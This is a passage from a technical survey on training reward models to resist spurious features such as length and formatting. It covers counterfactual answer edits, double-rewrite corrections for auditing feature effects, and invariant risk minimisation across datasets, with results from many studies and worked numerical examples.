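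They also tried ties between on-topic answers. One kind pairs an answer with its paraphrase. Another rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. The table shows each version's gain over RRM in percentage points.

| New training pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity pairs only | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| With ties under unrelated questions | +5.4 | +8.1 |
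| With ties between paraphrases | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| With ties between answers of matched content | +3.4 | +12.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the sensitivity pairs. Ties under unrelated questions added about 2 points on RewardBench but nothing on reWordBench, which tests invariance more directly. Matching the content of on-topic answers helped most on reWordBench. One would expect this if off-topic ties leave a reward model free to use surface features in on-topic answers. In RRM, leaving out the ties also barely changed the trained policy's results.

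An on-topic tie is correct only if the two answers are equally good, and a paraphrase can lose something from the original. Ties under an unrelated question avoid this problem because both answers are useless there, however they were rewritten.

### Changing length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, targeted only length. They had GPT-4o-mini edit the answers from 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won, in two ways. Content-fixed edits keep an answer's meaning but change its length to match the other answer's, for example by removing filler. Length-fixed edits keep the length but change the content, for example by removing details or substituting false ones.

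The researchers used the content-fixed edits to look for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A at 2.0 and a shorter answer B at 1.5. If A′, a shortened version of A with the same meaning, scores 1.2, the ranking has reversed. The researchers called a comparison biased if more than half of its content-fixed edits reversed the ranking. By this measure, 47.4% of the comparisons were biased.

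For each biased comparison, they added two kinds of training pair. In the first, B beats A′. In the second, A beats A″, a version of the same length with worse content. The intended ranking is

A″ < A′ = A < B

The invariance comes from assuming that A and A′ are equally good, so a verdict on one applies to the other. The training data did not include ties.

The researchers deleted all the original labels and ranked the answers with a reference reward model of 3 billion parameters instead of human judges. When A loses its lead after shortening, this shows that length was decisive for the reference model, not that B is better. B wins because the reference model prefers it at equal length, so the new label is only as accurate as that model's judgement of content.

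That judgement may have been poor. The fine-tuned reward models were all built from the same 3-billion-parameter language model, and the best of them scored 50.6% on RewardBench, compared with 48.6% for the baseline and about 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The baseline agreed with people in 24.9% of these cases, and the same model after full fine-tuning agreed in 49.3%. Always preferring the longer answer would score 0%, and choosing at random would score 50%. The method therefore removed most of the preference for length, but these tests give little sign that it improved the models' judgement of content.

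### Using edits only to weight real comparisons

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements, and uses edits to set how much each judgement counts. It does not label the edited answers.

A program with fixed rules edits the winning answer. It can remove headings and bullet points, delete repeated sentences, replace flattering or overconfident phrases, and shorten the answer if it is much longer than the losing answer. Edits to mathematical answers must keep every number and at least 85% of the words or word fragments.

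During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions. If m is the winner's lead over the loser and mₖ is its lead after edit k, then

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ · (share of edits after which the winner scores below the loser)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. For example, if the lead is 1.5 and two edits change it to 1.3 and 1.1, then s is 0.3 and the comparison gets a weight of 0.7. If the lead is 0.8 and removing the formatting turns it into −0.2, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. The weight multiplies the comparison's ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

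The weights have to be updated as the reward model learns. When the researchers computed them once before training, overall accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. When they recomputed them throughout training, it rose to 73.1%.

The largest gains were on RM-Bench Hard, where surface features are a less reliable guide to the right answer. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 41.3% to 50.0%, and by 4.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 49.8% to 54.4%. Chance is 50%, so the smaller model rose from below chance to chance level.

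The researchers also tried training on the edited pairs, still labeling the edited winner as better than the loser. This lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when the edited pairs had more weight. This suggests that a person's verdict may not carry over to an edited answer, although the extra pairs may have done harm for some other reason.

Like the reweighting described at the start, this method cannot add comparisons that the data lack, so the data must already include some in which the surface features favor the rejected answer.

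### Who decides which answer wins?

People did not label the new pairs in any of these methods.

| Method | Who makes the new pairs | Who decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | A program moves existing answers between prompts | A rule that on-topic answers beat off-topic ones |
| CROME | A language model edits answers | The same model, by naming what makes an answer better, and a rule for ties |
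| Length study | A language model edits answers | A reference reward model, and a rule that degraded answers lose |
| DynaCF | A program removes surface features | The original human judges, but a rule sets how much each judgement counts |

The fine-tuning in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also used a rule, since the answer with the added feature always lost.

Even the original labels in CROME's main experiments came from GPT-4, which rated the answers in UltraFeedback, although Srivastava and colleagues describe the dataset as human preference data. They assume that the true reward depends only on causal attributes, and they use a language model to identify those attributes. Editing an answer along one of these attributes therefore can't show whether the attribute causes human approval. Training on the original and edited answers teaches the reward model to follow an assumed definition of quality.

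There are still good reasons to do this. Rules and language models can produce hundreds of thousands of pairs, including combinations of features that rarely occur in recorded data. CROME's edits cost about $120, compared with about $300 for training the RRM baseline. Many of the labels are also uncontroversial. For example, an explanation of global warming clearly gets worse when it says that gases brighten the sky, but a hurried judge might miss the error. Human labels for edited pairs can be noisy. In the audit described earlier, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs.

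CROME's reward models also did more than copy the judgments of the language models that made their edits, since they were more accurate than those models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 85.0% of RewardBench pairs when it judged them directly, while the reward model trained on its edits was right on 87.9%. For Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. It may be easier for a language model to make an answer worse in a specified way than to tell which of two unfamiliar answers is better.

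The main objection is that the stipulated account can be wrong, and training then builds the mistake into the reward model. People in the earlier audit liked answers with lists, so a label that treated lists as irrelevant would misrepresent their approval. DynaCF has a milder form of this problem, because it can only reduce the influence of a person's choice, while the length study can reverse it. If people chose an answer partly because its list made it easier to read, removing the list will lower the answer's score, and DynaCF will give less weight to a sound judgement.

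Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the question. Srivastava and colleagues used formatting as a spurious attribute in their control experiment, but their language model listed format as a causal attribute for the global warming question, where the user had asked for a table. Both choices are reasonable. This favours choosing attributes separately for each question, as CROME does, over applying one list to everything. However, the result then depends on which attributes the language model picks. For 50 questions, Gemini's and Gemma's lists shared about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes, as judged by two other language models.

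Edited pairs also provide little information about trade-offs between attributes. In the global warming example, the language model gave accuracy an importance of 0.3 and conciseness 0.1, but the loss doesn't use these numbers. It treats the improved answer as preferred whichever attribute was improved. When one answer is more accurate and another more concise, the reward model has to learn from the original comparisons which attribute matters more.

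*PADMÉ* (2026) measured how often synthetic labels match people's choices, using pairs generated to test automatic evaluators of language-model agents. Three people judged each of 150 pairs. The synthetic labels matched the majority's choice in 73.3% of all pairs and in 84.6% of those that passed the filters. The judges agreed with each other more often on the pairs that passed, so the filters may partly have selected easy cases. Random errors at this rate would mostly shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. Consistent errors, such as always preferring the more formal answer, would teach the model a false cause of approval.

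Developers could find such errors by asking people to judge a sample of pairs for each common attribute. As calculated earlier, about 35 independent judgements are enough to tell a real tie from a 73% preference.

### From benchmark accuracy to a trained policy

Optimising a policy against a reward model is a stronger test than a benchmark, because benchmarks use fixed answers. Three of the four studies did this and evaluated the resulting policy with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for answer length.

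RRM and CROME used direct preference optimisation. Each training pair consisted of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest among several from the policy. The length study used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each cell shows the change when the new reward model replaces an ordinary one.

| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Policy's length-controlled win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
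|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 80.6% → 84.2% | 33.5% → 52.5% | 2,416 → 1,723 |
| CROME | 81.2% → 87.8% | 52.4% → 59.9% | 3,572 → 3,445 |
| Length study | 48.6% → 50.6% | 19.0% → 37.2% | 2,048 → 1,118 |
| DynaCF | 69.0% → 73.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The benchmark is RM-Bench for DynaCF and RewardBench for the others. The studies also used different data, policies and reference models, so the levels are not comparable between rows. But benchmark gains were a poor guide to policy gains. CROME had the largest gain on RewardBench and the smallest in win rate. The same method can also give very different results. RRM improved the win rate by 19.0 points in its own study, but by only 3.8 when Srivastava and colleagues repeated it with other data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* attributes such mismatches to causal Goodhart.

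CROME's results on length show the same gap. It was nearly 20 points more accurate than the ordinary reward model when the right answer was much shorter, but its policy wrote answers only 4% shorter. Before the adjustment for length, its policy won 78.5% of comparisons, slightly fewer than RRM's 79.6%.

In the length study, the policy did much better than expected from the near-chance benchmark scores. Its unadjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, although its answers were little more than half as long. Brevity alone does not explain this, because a policy trained with ODIN, a method that scores length and quality separately, wrote answers of about the same length and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%.

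Srivastava and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 to focus on content and ignore style, formatting, length and politeness unless these affected clarity or usefulness, so its criteria for quality were much the same as those reflected in the training pairs. CROME also picked more correct answers than the other reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the result does not depend on a judge's preferences.

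Their safety test shows how the reward models behaved under increasing pressure. It measured how often harmful prompts led to harmful answers.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

CROME slowed the rise, but choosing from more responses still made the output more harmful. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 7.6% to 6.0% with CROME. A likely explanation is that all three reward models tend to score answering above refusing, and a larger set of responses is more likely to include one that answers.

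## What if an edit changes more than intended?

A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct typing errors, remove odd phrases and make the tone more formal. If the longer version scores higher, the increase combines the effect of length with the effects of the other changes.

### How far do rewrites stray?

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, plot summaries and passages from novels, with instructions like "slightly longer" or "much more formal". They used fixed formulas to measure the reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length of each text before and after rewriting.

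With these four measurements as coordinates, each request is an arrow from the original text to a target, and each rewrite is an arrow from the original text to the result. The side effects are the part of the rewrite's arrow at right angles to the request, divided by the length of the rewrite's arrow. The median was 0.718 for the best Llama model. By Pythagoras, the part along the requested direction was then about 0.70, so a typical rewrite moved the text about as far sideways as in the requested direction. Each request named three of the four features, so some of this sideways movement came from changing those three in the wrong proportions. Telling a model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

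The models also tended to change features together when those features are correlated in ordinary text. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal, and it made larger errors when asked for text that was harder to read but less formal. This is a drawback when the edits are meant to break such correlations.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also change more than intended. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), gpt-5-mini changed the vocabulary of essays nearly three times as much as human writers did, though its instructions were for general revisions rather than one precise change. The side effects also depend on which model does the rewriting. According to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), GPT-5 added em dashes to 13 of 40 rewritten abstracts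 and Llama 4 Maverick to none, while Llama cut the word "we" from 28 of 40 and GPT-5 from 7. This is a reason to use several rewriters, as the automated search for biases did.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a correction for reward-model audits. They want to know the average treatment effect of a feature on the score:

ATE = average of [ r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) ]

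Here y(1) is the answer with the feature and y(0) is the same answer without it. Only one of the two exists, so an ordinary audit has a language model write the other and compares its score with the original's. RATE has the model rewrite its own rewrite to undo the change, then compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original's.

The researchers tested RATE on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typing errors, unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. A single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and puts the vowel's effect at −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. RATE compares the two rewrites, both free of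 the typing errors, and puts it at zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typing errors, while RATE's stayed near zero.

Suppose that length truly adds 0.2 to an answer's score, and that any rewriting adds 0.3 because it makes the text tidier. If a short original scores 1.0, the lengthened version scores 1.5, so length seems to add 0.5. If a long original scores 1.2, the shortened version scores 1.3, so length seems to subtract 0.1. Shortening the lengthened version gives a tidy short answer that scores 1.3. The difference between the two tidy versions is 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, which is the true effect of length.

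The correction fails if the second rewrite adds its own error. The table shows the estimated effect of length in this and other cases.

| | Short originals | Long originals | Average if 80% are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.38 |
| Two rewrites, no further error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Two rewrites, the second adds another 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Two rewrites, tidying adds 0.3 to lengthened text but 0.1 to shortened text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

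When errors build up from one rewrite to the next, short and long originals give different estimates. This difference is a useful warning, although the true effects can differ too. When the error depends on the direction of the edit, as in the last row, both estimates are wrong by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriting model edits, and if they add to the score separately from the feature under test. The second assumption would fail if a formal tone raised the reward model's score more in long answers than in short ones. RATE would then measure the effect of length in texts with the rewriting model's style, which might differ from the effect of length in the originals.

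Some rewrites also change the meaning. To make one review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite kept the "ex". Other features, such as sentiment, are not well defined for some texts. Two rewrites for sentiment turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

*RewardExplainer* provides some evidence that rewriting itself tends to raise scores. For eight of the nine combinations of trained explainer and reward model, adding a proposed feature raised the score more often than removing it lowered the score (65.3% versus 58.6% in one case). A general bonus for rewriting would produce this pattern, but so would features that are harder to remove than to add. Requiring both tests to succeed is a simple safeguard, because a bonus alone would raise the score even when the feature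 was removed, which fails the removal test.

### How much did the second rewrite matter?

Reber and colleagues report that single and double rewrites give significantly different estimates on real reward models. In the eight randomly chosen examples they print for length, the reward model ArmoRM gave the original answers an average score of 0.116. Length adds an average of 0.019 to the score when estimated with single rewrites, and 0.002 with double rewrites.

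A fixed bonus for rewriting cannot explain this gap, because four of the originals were short and four were long, so the bonus would have cancelled out. The short and long originals seem to have differed in more than length. After two rewrites, which should have restored the length, the short originals scored 0.025 higher on average than before and the long ones 0.009 lower. If features other than length add q₁ to the score of long originals, q₀ to that of short originals and q to that of rewritten text, then single rewrites overstate the effect of length by q − q₀ for short originals and q₁ − q for long ones. The average error is (q₁ − q₀)/2, half the error from comparing long answers with short ones.

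The double-rewrite estimate may also be small because RATE treats length as either long or short. If GPT-4o lengthened an answer by 200 words and then removed only 100, the two rewrites would differ in length by half as much as the original and the first rewrite did, and that alone would shrink the estimate. Reporting the lengths of all three versions would show whether this happened.

Across several reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of answers with and without the feature, and larger estimates for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The company NCSOFT had designed one of the models to correct biases in another, including a bias towards length. When measured with RATE, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared.

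Human judges raise the same problem, since they may also prefer tidier text. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had people compare two rewritten versions in their audit. When edits are used as training data, CROME partly guards against accidental changes by also pairing the answers with unrelated questions and labeling them as ties.

### Edits that cover too few features

Even clean edits can mislead a model in training if together they cover too little. Researchers learned this from text classification. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%.

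A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews was right on 80.0% of new originals but only 51.0% of revised reviews. Adding revised reviews to its training data raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 87.3%, while adding the same number of originals raised it only to 54.3%. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the verdict because the workers had kept them while reversing it. In 14 of 15 comparisons on unfamiliar data (Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts), five kinds of classifier did better when trained with the revisions than with an equal amount of original data.

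Results were less encouraging on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) argues that edits can teach a classifier to ignore useful features. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. An editor can make the sentence "the two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the word "two" appears equally often in true and false sentences, and the classifier learns to ignore numbers. Joshi and He proved that in a simple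 linear model, under their assumptions, such incomplete edits are worse than none when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

Their experiments showed the same pattern. A model trained on edits that only inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. On edits that added or removed a negation, it reached only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. Training on more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

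The edits also strengthened a spurious correlation in the original data between contradiction and negation words like "not". On test cases that had a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with ordinary data.

This risk is slightly different for reward models. As in the two-feature example, training on pairs that differ only in correctness can lower the weight on a feature that usually accompanies correctness. That is harmless if the feature is padding, but if it is clarity, which people do respond to, the reward model may learn to undervalue or even penalise it. A developer who edits answers for accuracy should therefore also edit them for the other qualities that people care about.

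### Checking the edits

People can check whether an edit changed only the intended feature, but they often disagree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged that 81.8% of rewritten claims kept their meaning, but their agreement on which ones did had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A study should have several people check each edit and report their level of agreement along with the share of edits that passed.

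Studies should also measure features that were not supposed to change. Software can count words, typing errors and headings, or calculate reading difficulty. To find unlisted differences, researchers can train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals. Kaushik and colleagues did this with their human-written revisions, and the best classifier was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score near 50% would be reassuring, but a higher score isn't necessarily a problem, because the classifier may be detecting the intended change.

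Another such test is to compare the scores of the original and the rewrite of its rewrite. In the worked example, the short original scores 1.0 and its twice-rewritten version scores 1.3, which reveals the bonus of 0.3. A third rewrite would show whether errors build up, because it should have the same length and score as the first. It would not reveal an error that depends on the direction of the edit, since the first and third rewrites both lengthen the text.

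How much error a study can tolerate depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use rewrites to find out which surface features sway a panel of language-model judges, then reduce their influence on the panel's verdict. They prove that the error in the estimated pattern of sensitivity is at most

2 (b + s) / L

where b is the systematic error, s is the error from having a limited number of pairs, and L is the strength of the judges' response to the intended change, all in squared score units. The same accidental changes therefore do more damage when the effect of interest is small. Imperfect edits can still be useful, though. Shin and Sala relied on automatic checks and, for many edits, on a rewriter with only 8 billion parameters, and their method beat every alternative they compared on 11 of 12 datasets.

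A placebo rewrite estimates the accidental effect directly. The researcher asks the same model to rewrite the answer without changing the feature under test, then subtracts the resulting change in score from the edit's measured effect. In the worked example, the placebo raises the score by 0.3, and subtracting that from the measured 0.5 leaves the correct 0.2. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) similarly compared edits that damaged a paper's reasoning with neutral edits, so that a reviewing system's reaction to any edit would not count as detecting the fault.

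A placebo edit works only if it changes the text as much as the real edit does. A model asked to change nothing important may return the text untouched. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a small Llama model copied the original in 13.2% of cases. Subtracting the effect of a copy corrects nothing, so researchers should report how many words the placebo and the real edit each changed.

Researchers can also test the whole procedure on a case where the answer is known, as Reber and colleagues did with vowels. *LIBERTy* (2026) provides such cases by generating texts from an explicit causal model. Changing one concept while holding the random inputs fixed produces the counterfactual text. Researchers can then compare other methods' estimates with the effect of that change.

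## Can invariance across datasets replace interventions?

Edits and interventional queries both require someone to change an answer, and the change is often less precise than intended. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) proposed a method called invariant causal prediction, which instead uses differences between existing datasets collected under different conditions, called environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) explains the reasoning by comparing each environment to an experiment on part of a causal system. If the experiments don't affect how people decide what to approve of, the relation between approval and its causes will be the same in every environment. Other correlations may change, and an analyst can discard those that do.

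The original method needs a list of measured features, which nobody has for free text. To avoid this requirement, Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. In IRM, a neural network learns its own features from data labelled by environment.

### Bullet points in two datasets

Suppose that every comparison is between a correct answer and a wrong one, and that exactly one of them uses bullet points. People choose the correct answer 75% of the time in every dataset. They also like clear explanations, which often come with bullet points, so the answer with bullet points wins 90% of the time in dataset A and 80% in dataset B. After developers optimise a policy, it puts bullet points on its worst explanations, and the answer with bullet points wins only 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume that correctness and bullet points are unrelated once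 we know which answer won. These numbers come from a test that IRM's inventors used, in which the two features were the shape and colour of handwritten digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified version of that test.

The table gives the chance that the correct answer wins.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B | A and B pooled | After optimisation |
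|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer has the bullet points | 96% | 92% | 94% | 25% |
| The wrong answer has the bullet points | 25% | 43% | 35% | 96% |
| All comparisons | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training pools A and B, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a weight of 1.10 to correctness and 1.73 to bullet points. The reward model therefore always predicts that the answer with bullet points will win, even when that answer is wrong and the other is correct. Its predictions are right 90% of the time in A and 80% in B, but only 10% after optimisation. A reward model with weights of 1.10 and 0 would be right 75% of the time in all three cases.

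Fitting each dataset separately shows which weight to trust. The best weight on bullet points is 2.20 in A and 1.39 in B, while the best weight on correctness is 1.10 in both. After optimisation, the best weight would be −2.20 on bullet points and still 1.10 on correctness.

### The objective and its practical version

IRM divides the reward model into a representation φ, which turns an answer into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into a score. If L_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

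minimise Σ_e L_e(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

provided that, in every environment e, no other predictor on φ has a lower loss than w

A representation that includes bullet points fails the condition, because A and B require different weights. Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors are invariant across all environments of this kind, one that uses correctness alone and one that ignores both features. The first has the lower loss, so IRM selects it.

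Solving this problem exactly is difficult, because each candidate φ requires a search for the best predictor in every environment. IRM's inventors proposed an approximation called IRMv1, in which φ produces the score itself and the predictor only multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + λ · (slope of L_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over φ

The slope shows whether making all scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in a dataset. For the correctness-only weights, the slope is zero in both datasets. For the pooled weights, it is −0.058 in A, where larger scores would fit better, and +0.058 in B, where smaller ones would.

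The squares of these slopes add up to only 0.0067, while the pooled weights have a total loss 0.42 lower than the correctness-only weights. The penalty strength λ must therefore exceed about 62 for the correctness-only weights to score better than the pooled ones on the IRMv1 objective. Developers cannot choose λ by checking accuracy on more data from A and B, because the model that follows bullet points is more accurate there. They need data in which the correlation has changed further, which is the situation the method is supposed to prepare for.

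IRM also selects for stability, and a stable feature need not be a cause. In the version Kamath and colleagues analyse, the label determines both features, so neither causes it. IRM can also reject a real cause if its effect varies between datasets. If hurried judges in dataset B chose the correct answer only 65% of the time, the best weight on correctness would be 0.62 there and 1.10 in A, and correctness would fail the same test as bullet points.

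### How many datasets are enough?

With two datasets, IRM can reject one misleading feature, but it can miss two if their changes between datasets cancel out. Suppose that one answer in each comparison also uses bold text, and that this answer wins 80% of the time in A and 90% in B, the reverse of the rates for bullet points. A rule could give each answer one point for bullet points and one for bold text, then choose at random if the scores are tied. This rule would pick the winner 85% of the time in both datasets and so pass IRM's test, although it would be right only 10% of the time if both correlations reversed. A third dataset in which both features won 80% of the time would let IRM reject the rule, because its accuracy there would be 80%.

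Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their model, the observations are a linear mixture of stable features and d unstable features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features if there are more than d environments. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features, even with unlimited data from each environment, and a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training loss than the best stable predictor. If all 84 features that Verhoeven and colleagues labelled in preference data were unstable, the guarantee would require 85 datasets.

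Their result for non-linear representations, which neural networks learn, is worse. A predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and agree with the best stable predictor on almost all data like the training data, yet behave like an ordinary model on data that are different enough. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is a serious problem for reward modelling, since policy optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not how often training would find it.

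Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with the practical version. It requires only that no rescaling of the scores helps, which is weaker than requiring that no other predictor helps, so some unstable predictors satisfy it. In their example, one feature predicts the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other does so 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the second, and 10% in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error losses.

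| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with rescaling only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The rescaling version relies on the unstable feature more than ordinary training does, and adding more training environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, does not fix this. IRMv1 has the same fault. All three predictors agree on which label is more likely and differ only in confidence. Confidence matters for a reward model because policy training uses the size of the difference between scores.

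Limited data also make invariance hard to test. In samples of 1,000 comparisons, the correct answer might by chance win 74% of the time in A and 76% in B, and a test that required exact invariance would then reject correctness. Kamath and colleagues call IRM extremely fragile to sampling. They also cite work by Ahuja, Wang and others arguing that IRM can beat ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, found in 2021 that well-tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on standard tests of generalisation to new environments.

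### Imitating an expert in several environments

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, applied invariance to imitation from recordings alone, with no expert to query and no simulator. Their method, ICIL, divides each observation into a shared part s and an environment-specific part η. It trains several networks together:

- A classifier tries to identify the environment from s, and the network that produces s learns to make this as hard as possible.
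- Another network predicts the next observation from s, η and the action, so that the two parts together keep the information needed to do so.
- A penalty reduces the information that s and η carry about each other.
- The policy sees only s and learns to predict the expert's action. A further penalty discourages actions that would lead to states unlike those in the recordings.

The researchers tested ICIL on four control tasks. In three, they added copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test environments, the multiplier was a random number between −1 and 1. In the fourth task, the Atari game BeamRider, they rotated the screen 10 degrees left or right for training and kept it upright for testing. ICIL consistently earned more reward than the alternatives. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to existing imitation methods generally did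 not help and made training less stable.

They also used intensive-care records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added variables that matched the doctor's action 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments, and 80% of the time in the test environment. Behavioural cloning predicted 78.3% of the test actions correctly, and adding IRMv1 raised this to 79.1%. IRMv1 lowered the accuracy of three other imitation methods by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points. ICIL predicted 85.5% of the test actions correctly.

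This is good evidence that several environments can help. But while IRM requires the expert's response to s to be the same everywhere, ICIL also requires s itself to have the same distribution everywhere. If one hospital had sicker patients, the severity of their illness would help identify the hospital, so ICIL would tend to remove it from s, even though severity is a good reason to use a ventilator. This problem did not arise in the test because all three environments came from the same database and the researchers added the differences between them.

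### Treating experts as environments

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of comparisons. When several experts provide the demonstrations, they share a goal but have different habits. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) therefore treats each expert as an environment and adds the IRMv1 penalty when training the reward function.

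In a small grid world, three groups of experts took different paths to the same corner and contributed very unequal numbers of trajectories. Without the penalty, the learned reward followed the recorded paths too closely. Adding the penalty produced a reward that reflected all of the paths and gave more useful guidance towards the goal.

The researchers then used five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations for each. They learned a reward function with AIRL, a method that trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. After changing the simulated physics, they trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table gives these policies' true reward after a change in the robot's body mass. The smoothness penalty is a standard way to keep the output of a network like AIRL's from changing too abruptly.

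| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The researchers repeated this with two other learning methods. The invariance penalty had a higher average than no penalty in all 15 combinations of robot and method, and a higher average than the smoothness penalty in 14. But many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For Ant, the standard deviation was 935 with the invariance penalty and 1,583 with the smoothness penalty.

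It is harder to tell whether invariance caused the improvement. The smoothness penalty, which does not use environments, produced most of the gain for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, so the experts did not have distinct habits like those in the grid world. They also chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, and say the best value depends strongly on the task and the data.

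*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), an earlier study by two of the researchers, shows how much the choice of strength can matter. They added the same penalty to two imitation methods on a navigation task, using four strengths and four training schedules. For seven of the eight combinations of method and schedule, at least one strength did better than no penalty. But the penalty helped in 16 of the 32 comparisons and hurt in the other 16. Its results on simulated robots were better. With one of the imitation methods, for example, it raised the Ant robot's reward from 2,163 to 4,291.

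### Reward models for new kinds of text

Zheng and colleagues applied a related idea, group-invariant learning, to language models in 2023. Their method automatically sorts the data into groups on which performance differs as much as possible, then trains the policy to do well on the hardest groups. The goal is consistent performance across groups, rather than the consistent relation between features and approval sought in IRM.

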